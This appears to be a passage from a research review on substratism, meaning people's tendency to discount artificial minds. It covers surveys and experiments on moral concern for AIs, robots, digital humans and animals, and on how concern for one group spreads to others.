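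Substratism also predicted putting animals ahead of AIs, which helps to explain how someone could be strongly substratist without being speciesist. A woman who gives half her salary to a dog shelter may think it absurd to spend any of it on software, because the dogs are flesh and blood. If people rank living things above artificial ones, rather than humans above everything else, they group dogs with humans, and caring about animals may do little to make them care about machines.

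The five studies could have missed a weak correlation, though. They averaged about 425 people each, which gives a margin of error of about 0.10 either way around a correlation. A true correlation of 0.07, which SDO alone could produce between racism and substratism, would often be indistinguishable from zero. A single study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence against a strong shared cause than against a weak one.

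### Whether concern for animals and concern for AI go together

Nationally representative surveys have larger samples, and they measure concern instead of prejudice. The main one is the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, first ran at the end of 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults, who responded to the same statements about sentient AIs, animals and the environment, such as that they "deserve to be included in the moral circle".

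About 48% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 45% for 2023, with no significant change in the average answer. Americans were therefore almost evenly divided, which leaves plenty of disagreement that a shared trait could explain. In the 2021 survey, they placed animals and the environment well ahead of AIs.

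People's levels of concern for animals, the environment and AIs were positively correlated in 2021, and vegans showed more moral consideration for AIs than meat-eaters did. Pauketat and colleagues see this as a possible sign that concern spreads from one kind of being to another, but there are simpler explanations.

Some people agree with almost any statement. In these questions, agreeing meant expressing concern whether the subject was a pig, a forest or a robot, so this habit would have pushed all the answers in the same direction. Participants also rated their support for global bans on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which provides a partial check. A strong habit of agreeing should have made support for the bans rise with concern for AI, but the two were uncorrelated.

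The check is not conclusive, because a real conflict between caution and concern could have cancelled out the habit's effect. In a separate 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, people who were more cautious about AI tended to care less about how humans treat it, which is some evidence of such a conflict (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*).

People may also want to appear kind, and someone who has just said that animals matter may feel awkward saying that a sentient robot does not. Donations are less open to this objection because they cost money. In their 2022 study, Pauketat and Anthis let participants keep a $2 bonus or give any part of it to a choice of five organisations. The average gift was 29 cents, and the two most popular recipients were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. People who gave more were slightly less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations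 of fairness (a correlation of −0.15) and slightly more supportive of policies to protect them (0.13). The other organisations work on long-term risks or on reducing suffering, so the gifts did not measure only concern for animals, but the result suggests a small, real link between concern for animals and concern for AIs.

Diet predicted giving better than anything else in that study, but participants who avoided some or all animal products did not differ significantly from meat-eaters in how much mind they expected future AIs to have or in how far they excluded AIs. This conflicts with the national survey's finding about vegans. The difference may come from definitions, because Pauketat and Anthis put everyone with a restricted diet into one group, which could include people who gave up beef for their health and have no particular reason to be concerned about AIs.

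In their 2022 study, Pauketat and Anthis also ran a factor analysis on 38 items about moral consideration and mind. This method groups answers that rise and fall together. The table lists nine of the 12 moral circle entities and their loadings on the cluster that contained most of them.

| Entity | Loading |
|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | 0.78 |
| Neighbour | 0.70 |
| Charity worker | 0.70 |
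| Refugee | 0.68 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.57 |
| Chicken | 0.49 |
| Murderer | 0.43 |
| AI | 0.16 |
| Robot | 0.13 |

Participants who were more concerned about refugees also tended to be more concerned about chickens, as research on speciesism and prejudice would suggest. Concern for robots and AIs hardly belonged to this cluster. It grouped partly with support for AI rights and partly with concern for apple trees, in a small cluster of unusual candidates for moral concern. This pattern weakens the case for one factor behind attitudes to races, animals and machines, especially because participants answered all nine questions in the same format, which tends to make answers look more alike than they are.

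Concern for AI formed a separate cluster, but it could still be related to concern for people and animals, because Pauketat and Anthis allowed the clusters to correlate. The study had 283 participants, a modest number for sorting 38 answers into six clusters, so the exact loadings could differ in another sample.

Average ratings can give a misleading impression of a shared factor. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for various AIs on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains received 3.43 and exact digital copies of animals 3.07, so the usual ranking of humans above animals also held for digital beings. But these averages don't show whether people who rank pigs low also rank machines low. The whole public could prefer copies of humans to copies of animals even if people's speciesism were unrelated to their substratism.

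### Whether less prejudiced groups care more about AI

The main AIMS surveys did not measure SDO, racism or sexism, so the evidence has to come partly from comparing groups of people. The most useful comparison available is by political orientation. American conservatives tend to score higher on both SDO and speciesism, so if the same disposition governed attitudes to AI, they should also show less concern for AI.

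In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey outside the AIMS project, 1,061 American adults rated from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups. The survey asked them to assume that sentient AI exists. Sentient AI averaged 50, compared with 73 for animals and 94 for people living in the country. Only corporations scored lower, at 48. A third of respondents thought that sentient AI includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and 48% thought so of animals.

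Liberals wanted significantly more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to regard some sentient AIs as persons. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether sentient AI should be able to bring a lawsuit. The published p-values and sample size imply correlations with politics of roughly 0.13 for protection, 0.08 for personhood and 0.04 for lawsuits.

In the personhood result, the odds of saying yes rose by about 10% with each step towards the liberal end of a seven-step scale. If a third of centrists said yes, so would about 27% of strong conservatives and 40% of strong liberals, which means most people at both ends of the scale would still say no.

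Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, found links of similar size in the pooled 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys of 2,401 people. Participants imagined a future in which sentient AIs are widespread. More conservative people were less likely to think that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary (correlation of −0.14) or that it would be important to reduce the share of AIs that are unhappy (−0.12). These are forecasts about an imagined world, so they are only indirect evidence of moral concern, although it is hard to call advocacy necessary without making a value judgement.

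By comparison, conservatism correlated with speciesism at 0.25 in the survey by Caviola and colleagues and at 0.39 in the American sample of Dhont and colleagues. Political differences over AI are therefore much smaller than those over animals, though they are fairly consistent. In the 2023 survey on AI safety, Pauketat and colleagues found that political orientation was among the most reliable predictors of attitudes to AI, along with age, gender, religion and exposure to AI. But with 1,099 people, even a correlation of 0.06 would be statistically significant, so a reliable predictor can explain very little of the variation in attitudes.

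Differences between men and women support the same conclusion. Men scored about 0.9 points higher than women on the seven-point speciesism scale, one of the larger gaps in that research. In the 2022 study, Pauketat and Anthis found a gap of only 0.08 points in how far people excluded AIs, also on a seven-point scale. The gap was not significant, and women (grouped with non-binary participants) excluded AIs slightly more. Whatever makes women less speciesist than men in these surveys does not seem to make them less likely to exclude AIs.

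Global citizenship is another rough indicator of low prejudice, because it involves valuing diversity and feeling responsible for people elsewhere. Participants who scored higher on it had broader moral circles (coefficient 0.23), but only two of the 12 entities in that measure were artificial. Its coefficient was 0.16 for expected mind and −0.16 for exclusion of AIs. Both were in the direction of more concern for AI, but neither remained significant after the correction for multiple tests.

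If SDO extends to machines, we would also expect people who want AIs to stay beneath humans to care less about them. Participants in the AIMS surveys rated the statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", probably the surveys' closest measure of belief in human supremacy over machines. Most Americans agreed with it in 2021. In the 2023 survey on AI safety, agreement with it had no clear relation to concern for how humans treat AIs. A single statement that most people accept may be too crude a measure to reveal a link. Even so, many people apparently see no conflict between keeping machines subordinate and treating them decently.

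### What a weak correlation means for prediction

If anti-prejudice attitudes predicted concern for AI, an organisation could look for supporters of AI welfare among people who already oppose racism. How useful that would be depends on the size of the correlation, r. If both attitudes follow a bell curve, the share of people above the median on one attitude who are also above the median on the other is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. That share is 53% for a correlation of 0.1 and 63% for a correlation of 0.4, compared with 50% if the attitudes were unrelated.

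The table applies the formula to the surveys' correlations, ignoring minus signs. The last column covers people in the top tenth on the first attitude, who should be the easiest to predict.

| Correlation | Example | Above the median on both, out of 100 above it on one | Above the median on the second, out of 100 in the top tenth on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Racism and substratism, if SDO is the only link | 52 | 55 |
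| 0.10 | Within the range for politics and attitudes to AI | 53 | 57 |
| 0.16 | SDO and substratism | 55 | 61 |
| 0.40 | SDO and speciesism | 63 | 77 |
| 0.51 | Seeing mind in AI and expecting a need for AI rights advocacy | 67 | 84 |

If a charity for AI welfare wrote to 10,000 people with above-median opposition to racism, at a correlation of 0.07 it would reach about 5,220 people with above-average concern for AI, 220 more than if it had picked names at random. If an animal charity wrote to a similar list of people who dislike hierarchy, at a correlation of 0.4 it would reach about 6,310 people with above-average concern for animals.

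The last row of the table comes from the pooled AIMS data, in which Pauketat and colleagues also asked how far current AIs can think and feel. People who rated them as more able to do so were much more likely to expect a need for AI rights advocacy. Describing AIs as sentient also raises support for their rights. In the 2023 surveys, Anthis and colleagues found that 27% of Americans supported legal rights for AIs in general, and 38% supported them for sentient AIs. This 11-point gap is almost as large as the estimated 13-point gap between strong conservatives and strong liberals on personhood. However, the two rights questions went to different samples, and the survey about AIs in general dealt more with safety, so some of the gap may come from the survey context.

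These results suggest that people's beliefs about whether machines can feel predict their concern for AI better than their attitudes to immigrants or hierarchy do. They do not establish that the belief causes the concern, because both answers come from the same questionnaire, and someone may credit AI with feelings and favour its protection simply because they are fond of it.

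## Experiments on whether people discount minds for being artificial

People show less concern for artificial minds than for human ones, even when researchers describe the two as identical. But many participants don't believe that description, so much of the gap may come from doubt that machines can feel rather than from low regard for machines that do.

### Separating disbelief from prejudice

Suppose a woman shows half as much concern for a robot as for a person. She may think there is only a 50% chance that the robot feels anything. Or she may be certain that it feels and count its feelings for half as much because it is a machine. In simple terms,

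concern = probability that the being can feel × weight given to its feelings

and both 0.5 × 1 and 1 × 0.5 equal 0.5. Only a low weight counts as substratism.

The usual solution is to describe two beings with the same mind, one biological and one artificial, and ask how wrong it would be to harm each. If participants accept the description, they think both beings are equally likely to have that mind, so any remaining gap in their answers reflects how much moral weight they give it. The design fails if the description covers only behaviour, since a sceptic can accept that a robot talks like a person and still doubt that it feels. It also fails if participants don't believe the description, or if the question measures something other than moral concern, such as how pleasant the robot would be to deal with.

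### Robots that pass for human

Julian De Freitas and colleagues applied part of this design in the six experiments of *Anti Robot Speciesism*. They showed some participants a photograph of a person and called it a human, and showed others the same photograph but called it an advanced humanoid robot. The face was constant, so any difference in the ratings came from what participants thought they were looking at. Four of the experiments compared a human with an identical-looking robot in this way:

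| Experiment | People | Rating, from 0 to 10 | Human | Robot | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with an encounter | 7.01 | 5.67 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort shopping at its pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 201 | Service in a health shop | 6.83 | 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 610 | Service in a shop | 6.44 | 5.67 | 0.30 |

The fifth experiment found the smallest gap. It had the largest sample and was the only one of the four that De Freitas and colleagues preregistered. None of these ratings measures moral standing, since a shopper may prefer a human pharmacist and still think it would be wrong to hurt a robot one. The results on what participants thought was inside the robots are more relevant.

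In the second experiment, the woman in the photograph scored 8.60 for having consciousness and a soul, and the robot with the same face scored 1.68. But participants had read only that the robot could help customers, answer questions and work as a cashier, so doubting that it had a soul did not contradict the description.

Participants in the third experiment read a stronger description. The robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", meaning that they would look and move like humans, pass for human in long conversations and do any work a human employee can do. The robot still scored only 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the human. The description gave examples only of appearance and behaviour, so participants could still reasonably doubt that the robot felt anything.

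De Freitas and colleagues argue that people judge the robot not to be alive, infer that it lacks these inner qualities, and therefore rate it lower. They estimate the effect through this whole chain at 1.07 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 2.33, so the effect could be close to zero. Ratings of aliveness also nearly duplicated the label. The published gap implies a correlation of about 0.79 between the two, which makes it hard to separate the effect of biology from the effects of the other differences between a robot and a person, such as having a manufacturer and an owner.

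The choice of qualities also matters. In a preliminary study, 98 people rated consciousness and having a soul as intangible. These are the qualities people can most easily justify doubting in a robot, because no conversation could prove that it has a soul.

The fourth experiment changed beliefs about robot minds instead. In it, 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then wrote down why the argument was probably true. Belief in robot minds averaged 6.36 among people who heard the case for them and 3.02 among those who heard the case against. The first group was also more comfortable with a robot serving them in a shop (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87). Both groups saw the same robot, so changing beliefs about its mind was enough to change attitudes. But the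 writing task may have inflated the effect by encouraging people to sound persuaded.

Two days before the fifth experiment, participants rated four statements, including "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". About 65% of them scored above 4.4 out of 10, and this group rated the robot's service 1.27 points below the human's. The rest rated the two about equally. This fits the idea that some people are biased against robots and others aren't. But participants in another group, who first believed the employee was human and later learned it was a robot, also marked it down, to 5.53, regardless of their earlier answers. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they may have resented the deception.

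Preliminary interviews had already suggested that both explanations apply. Most interviewees preferred humans to robots even after hearing that they would be indistinguishable. Many said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is almost pure substratism. Interviewees also thought that robots would lack consciousness or empathy, which fits the disbelief explanation.

### Dangerous work and the parallel with meat

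The sixth experiment asked directly about moral concern and tested whether people's interests shape their beliefs about minds. All participants read about a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally" and watched a video in which a computer-generated person introduced itself as the robot. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots work in radioactive mines, where radiation eventually kills them. A third read that the robots eventually die because their parts wear out with age, to check whether the mere mention of death mattered. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 81 people who failed a comprehension check, which left 519.

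| Description | Robot can understand harm (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Wears out with age | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Dies from work in radioactive mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values. It is hard to justify sending a being with feelings to die in a mine, so people persuade themselves that it does not understand what is happening to it.

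Research on meat eating suggested the idea. Many people love animals and also eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. In a 2011 experiment by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues, people judged kangaroos less capable of suffering when the researchers classed them as food. De Freitas and colleagues adapted their questions about understanding harm from that study.

The parallel is only partial, because a person who eats a pig benefits from thinking that pigs feel little, while the participants got nothing from the imaginary mine. The experiment did not measure discomfort. It also had no group that read about humans doing the same work, so it cannot show that people treat robots worse than they would treat human miners.

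Denial of mind also explains only part of the drop in concern. Moral concern fell by 15.8 points compared with the group that learned nothing more. In the published mediation analysis, the belief that the robot understood less accounts for 4.2 of those points, or about 26%. Compared with the group whose robots wore out with age, the share is about 35%. At least some of the rest may have come from participants taking the job as a sign that the robots are expendable. That would be closer to what theories of hierarchy predict, because people would care less about the robot without doubting its mind.

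### Digital humans whom people do not believe can suffer

In a 2024 online experiment, 397 American participants, representative of the country in age, gender and politics, read about future computers that simulate people's bodies and brains in exact detail. They were told explicitly that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They then rated the digital humans from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human.

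| Average rating | Digital humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | 54 | 87 |
| Badness of harming them | 44 | 84 |
| Intelligence | 77 | 57 |

The text had given 100 as the right answer for suffering, but the average answer was 54, so many participants did not accept it. If 57% or more had answered at least 95, the average would have been above 54 even if everyone else had answered 0. At least 43% therefore answered below 95, rating digital humans' capacity to suffer noticeably below a human's.

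The researchers concluded that scepticism about sentience explains most of the low concern for digital humans and that "pure substratism" explains little, but called for more research to separate the two. People who rated a being's capacity to suffer 10 points higher rated harming it 6.5 points worse, on average. A 10-point difference in intelligence added only 1.2 points.

The same figures suggest that scepticism explains somewhat more than half of the discount. Harming a digital human scored about 40 points lower than harming a chimpanzee. Digital humans were rated about 34 points lower on perceived suffering, and each 10 points of perceived suffering added 6.5 points to the score, so this difference accounts for 22 of the 40. Digital humans were also seen as slightly more intelligent, which should have raised their score, so about 20 points remain unexplained. Careless answers on a single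 slider could hide part of the effect of scepticism, in which case the true remainder would be smaller. But some people may have rated digital humans' suffering low because they already cared little about them, and the remainder would then understate substratism.

Scepticism about machine feeling is common. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones, in which a total of 3,455 people were asked to imagine AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, participants thought these systems about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. They gave higher ratings if experts said the system was conscious, if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain or if it had a body.

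Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 26 entities, including 14 existing AI systems. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated a robot dog called Jennie the most capable of feeling of the AIs, but still far below an ant.

Such doubt may be reasonable. Most experts surveyed for Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, but their reasons for doubt included the possibility that experience requires a biological body. Many participants in the robot experiments assumed roughly the same thing. In an interview (PRISM, *Transcript*), Caviola warned of possible selection bias in the survey, which was very long.

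### The animal counterpart

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) dealt with the problem of disbelief for animals by excluding participants who did not accept the description. In the first of their six studies, Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans with either lower or higher mental capacities. The text said that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities and that all could feel pain equally. Participants then rated the capacities, and the researchers excluded the 41 out of 296 who rated a chimpanzee at least 5 points out of 100 below a human at the same level.

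Participants then chose which of two individuals with a fatal disease should get the only dose of medicine. They could also answer that saving either would be equally right, which avoids the main problem with forced choices. A second study included imaginary chimpanzees with human-level or greater capacities.

| Dilemma | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
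| Both impaired human and chimpanzee have higher capacities | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee more capable than impaired human | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Equal capacities, including human-level and above | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee more capable, including human-level and above | 53% | 18% | 29% |

The first study had 250 participants after all exclusions and the second had 253. In both, most people preferred the human even when they accepted that the chimpanzee's mind was equal. The first study's results were similar when Caviola and colleagues also excluded people who thought chimpanzees suffer less. Disbelief that the minds were equal therefore cannot explain most of the preference, and people do give a mind less weight because of its species.

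Mental capacity still affected whom people chose to save. When both individuals belonged to the same species, 48% would save the more capable chimpanzee but only 32% the more capable human. Higher scores on the Speciesism Scale predicted favoring the more capable individual among chimpanzees but not among humans. People therefore seem to count limited abilities against animals more than against humans.

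People can favour humans without believing that humans rank higher. In later studies, Caviola and colleagues found that many participants thought every species should put its own members first, so an intelligent alien should save another alien before a human. Similarly, a parent who saves their own child first need not think other children are worth less. Other participants thought that humans matter more in an absolute sense, even to non-humans. Social dominance orientation (SDO) should predict this second view, because only it is about rank.

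### What would decide between the readings

The digital-humans experiment resembles *Humans first* but lacks its exclusion rule. Excluding everyone who rated digital humans at least 5 points below humans on suffering would have removed at least 43% of the sample. The remaining participants' answers would have been very informative.

| Possible test | If people mainly doubt that machines feel | If people mainly devalue machines as such |
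|---|---|---|
| Compare concern among participants who accept that the machine feels as a human does | About equal | Lower for the machine |
| Give a machine and a brain-injured patient the same stated chance of being conscious | About equal | Lower for the machine |
| Present strong evidence that the machine feels | Concern rises almost to the human level | Concern rises, but a large gap remains |

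Bias may cause disbelief, so comparing only people who accept the description could exclude much of the substratism along with the disbelief. Stating the same chance of consciousness for both beings avoids this problem, because participants don't have to be certain that either one is conscious.

All three tests compare machines with humans, so a gap could come from loyalty to the human species rather than an objection to the machine's material. To tell these apart, researchers could add an alien made of flesh whose mind matches the machine's. People who only put humans first should favour the human over both and treat the alien and the machine alike, while people who object to the material should favour the alien over the machine. People who score higher on the substratism scale are more likely to put animals ahead of AIs, which suggests an objection to the material, but participants in those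 dilemmas may have thought that animals feel and AIs do not.

*Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) extended the animal design to different age groups. It presented children and adults in the United States and Spain with dilemmas involving humans and monkeys, and varied species and cognitive capacity independently. The equivalent study for AI would independently vary what a mind is made of and whether it can feel, and ask participants whether they believed each description.

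Researchers could also measure concern by what people give up. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, Allen, Lewis and Caviola (2025) had 394 people play an economic game in which they could "harm" ChatGPT-4 for a small payment, after it had generated text claiming it could suffer. Someone who gives up money to spare a chatbot probably has some concern for it, even if they would say in a survey that it feels nothing.

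### How much depends on what the AI does

People discount some machines more than others. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of AI descriptions each and asked which AI in each pair would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random on seven of 11 features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed an AI's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. Unless otherwise marked, the table compares having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

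| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgements | +23.7 |
| Expressing emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognising emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperating with humans | +17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | +15.9 |
| Trying to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Using human language | +11.3 |
| Acting without human control | +10.6 |
| Having a complex program | +9.1 |
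| High intelligence, compared with some | +8.4 |
| Working for a business, compared with companionship | −9.9 |

Expressing emotions may matter because participants take it as evidence of feeling. That explains less well why moral judgement and cooperation matter, since an uncooperative being can suffer as much as a helpful one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and reserve their concern for AIs with good intentions.

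An AI's purpose also affected participants' concern. They were less concerned about AIs that worked for a business, provided entertainment or served as experimental subjects than about companions. This resembles the lower concern for robot miners, although companions may simply seem more likable.

The experiment compared AIs only with one another, so it cannot show how much people discount them relative to humans. Ladak and colleagues also described the AIs' behaviour rather than their feelings, because some people think machines can never feel. Participants therefore had to decide what the behaviour meant. Four later experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, described an AI directly as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's moral consideration for it more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy made it seem more threatening.

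### The missing measure of dominance

The robot experiments, the digital-humans experiment, *Humans first* and the comparison of AI features report no measure of SDO or of prejudice against human groups. De Freitas and colleagues measured attitudes to robots, Caviola and colleagues measured speciesism, and Ladak and colleagues asked about political views. The experiments can therefore show that people discount artificial beings on average, but not whether those who do so most are also more prejudiced against immigrants or more attached to hierarchy. Evidence on that question comes from surveys such as those behind the scale in *Substratism*.

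Adding an SDO questionnaire to the existing designs would not always be enough to detect an effect. In the fifth robot experiment, each participant judged either a human or a robot, so the test would have to compare SDO's correlation with the ratings across two groups of about 200 people. If that correlation were 0.16 for the robot and 0 for the human, the experiment would have had about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. If each participant had rated both, as people in *Humans first* compared humans with chimpanzees, about 300 people would have given an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 between SDO and the difference between the two ratings.

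The experiment on dangerous work could be especially useful because cognitive dissonance and social dominance orientation (SDO) lead to different predictions. Dissonance requires some discomfort at exploiting a being with a mind. People high in SDO accept that some groups serve others, so they may feel less discomfort and have less reason to deny that the robot understands harm. If so, learning about the mine should make them see less mind in the robot, but by a smaller amount than it does for egalitarians. But if they regard robots as a low-ranking group, it should reduce their moral concern for the robot more than it reduces egalitarians' concern.

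## Experiments on whether concern for one group spreads to others

People who become more tolerant of one group often become more tolerant of similar groups, but there is little evidence that this extends to other species or machines. The best evidence for this carry-over, which psychologists call transfer, comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a treatment meant to change their attitudes to one group and then measure their attitudes to another.

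### Contact with one group and attitudes to others

Most research on transfer tests the effects of contact between groups. Across 515 studies, people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.22, according to *Intergroup Contact Effects via Ingroup Distancing among Majority and Minority Groups*. The benefit may extend to other groups. In 1997 the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew found that majority-group members in France, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands who had friends from a minority also felt warmer towards minorities that were not present in their country. A review, *Reducing prejudice in the society at large*, gives the example of someone who gets on well with immigrants and becomes friendlier to gay people.

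Tolerant people are more likely to make friends across group lines, so friendship may be a result of tolerance. Pettigrew (2009), in *Secondary Transfer Effect of Contact*, used German surveys that followed the same people over time. He found that the effect of contact transfers only to groups that resemble the contacted group in stereotypes, status or stigma. He also found that contact and prejudice affect each other, which inflates estimates of transfer that ignore earlier contact. *Secondary transfer effects of intergroup contact* reports surveys of 1,653 people in Cyprus, 1,973 in Northern Ireland and 275 in Texas, plus one that followed 411 people in Northern Ireland over time. Contact with one group still predicted attitudes to others after the researchers allowed for several alternative explanations.

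Experiments with random assignment are rarer. Swart, Lolliot and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence for the Secondary Transfer Effect*, describe a school exchange programme in Jaffa, Israel, that brought together Jewish and Palestinian third and fourth graders. Fifteen months after it ended, pupils from the exchange classes still had better attitudes to Ethiopians, who were not part of the programme, than pupils from the comparison classes. They also review a study of American students whose university assigned them roommates. Living with a Black roommate improved attitudes to Latinos, and living with a Latino roommate improved attitudes to Black people. But contact with Asian American roommates tended to make attitudes to other groups more negative, especially among White students.

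Swart and colleagues randomly assigned 116 White South African women to complete a task designed to create closeness with a Black woman working with the researchers, to watch a White friend do so, or to do neither. Both kinds of contact improved attitudes to Black South Africans, which in turn improved attitudes to Coloured South Africans (the country's term for a group of mostly mixed ancestry). These effects persisted at a later follow-up. Contact did not directly increase trust, but women whose attitudes to Black people improved did come to trust Coloured people more. The two groups share a history of exclusion under apartheid, so the result fits Pettigrew's conclusion that transfer depends on similarity.

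Transfer is not entirely reliable even among human groups. Swart and colleagues cite three recent studies that each surveyed people three times, and only one found that positive contact with one group improved attitudes to others. They suggest the timing may have been wrong, since attitudes may take months to spread and may fade without further contact.

### Two ways for a change to spread

Pettigrew's results suggest that warmth towards one group spreads to groups that people associate with it. Alternatively, contact with one group could weaken social dominance orientation (SDO) and so improve attitudes to every low-ranking group. The second mechanism could more plausibly extend to animals and machines, since neither closely resembles a human minority.

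The best evidence for it is another roommate study, by Shook and colleagues in 2016, which Swart and colleagues also review. After one semester, students with a roommate of a different race had lower SDO and warmer attitudes to other racial groups than students with a roommate of their own race. The lower SDO statistically accounted for the warmer attitudes. But the roommates came from several groups, and the study did not track whom else the students met. A White student with a Black roommate may have got to know the roommate's Latino friends, so direct contact with Latino people could explain part of the result.

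A 2014 experiment by Joyce and Harwood supports spread by association. Participants watched a video of a volunteer border patrolman meeting a family of illegal immigrants. The effects carried over to attitudes towards related groups, but not towards old people or White people. If the video had weakened a general preference for hierarchy, attitudes towards old people should have improved too, because old people are one of the low-status groups that the common factor in prejudice covers. AI systems have even less in common with immigrants than old people do, so spread by association would benefit them little.

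### From animals to people

The interspecies model of prejudice predicts that concern for animals spreads to people, because comparing a group to animals demeans it less when animals have a higher standing. In 2010 Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson tested this by giving students texts about how humans and animals compare. Students who read that animals are similar to humans saw immigrants as more human, felt more empathy for them and were more inclined to see them as part of a shared group.

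In 2012 Bastian, Costello, Hodson and Loughnan reported three studies in which comparing animals to humans widened moral concern and reduced speciesism, while comparing humans to animals did not. The third study extended the finding to marginalized groups of people. A likely reason is that comparing animals to humans makes humans the reference point, so someone who reads that elephants mourn their dead as people do learns that elephants have something people value. Reading that people fight over territory as baboons do gives no reason to think better of baboons, and perhaps gives a reason to think worse of people.

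These experiments come closest to showing that a change in attitudes to another species can change attitudes to people. They also count against the simplest version of the theory, that SDO alone connects the two, since there is no obvious reason why a short text about animals would change how much someone likes hierarchy. However, participants answered questions immediately after reading the text, so the results are weak evidence about lasting attitudes. Costello and Hodson also worked on both projects, so replications by other teams would be valuable.

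### Imagining the life of a pig or a digital worker

Perspective-taking, or imagining what another being thinks and feels, is another common treatment for prejudice. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments on taking the perspective of animals and AI. In the first, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig that lived in a crowded shed until its slaughter. In the second, 273 Americans read about an emulation, a digital copy of a human brain, that worked in unpleasant conditions in a factory until its owners shut it down as obsolete.

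Each experiment had three groups. One was told to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, another was told to stay objective and detached, and the third received no special instructions. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales. Higher speciesism and substratism scores mean that participants gave less moral weight to animals and AI, respectively.

| Outcome | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
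|---|---|---|---|
| **Pig experiment** | | | |
| Concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Concern for farmed animals | 5.13 | 4.89 | 5.00 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| **Emulation experiment** | | | |
| Concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

None of the five outcomes differed significantly between the groups. The instructions did change what people paid attention to. Readers who tried to imagine the pig's feelings rated their focus on those feelings at 4.17 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.73 for those who tried to stay objective. But this did not reliably raise concern even for the pig, so there was hardly any increase that could have spread. The imagining group and the group without instructions differed by 0.40 points in concern for pigs. That difference might be real, since groups of 90 are often too small to detect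 an effect of that size.

Ladak and colleagues did find indirect effects. Compared with staying objective, perspective-taking increased empathy and feelings of closeness to the pig, and people with more of both were more concerned about pigs. The standardized indirect effects on concern about pigs were 0.09 through empathy and 0.07 through closeness, both in favour of perspective-taking. The rest of the effect favoured staying objective by 0.11, so the total was small (0.06 in favour of perspective-taking) and not significant. Ladak and colleagues speculate that readers who stayed objective may have reasoned their way to the view that species is irrelevant.

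The indirect effects are weak evidence of transfer because the second step, from empathy to speciesism or substratism, is only a correlation. Participants who already cared about pigs probably felt more empathy while reading, whatever instructions they received. When Ladak and colleagues controlled for personal distress, the paths through empathy to speciesism and substratism were no longer significant.

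The indirect effects extended from the pig to animals in general and from the emulation to artificial beings in general, which offers some clues about how far concern might spread. When Ladak and colleagues controlled for each participant's average concern for dogs, other people, rocks, trees and family, the effects in the pig experiment shrank by about a third. This suggests that some of the concern was not specific to animals. In the emulation experiment, which used the same list plus farmed pigs, the control made almost no difference, so any extra concern for emulations seems to have stayed with artificial beings. Ladak and colleagues did not report whether imagining a pig's life changed attitudes to AI.

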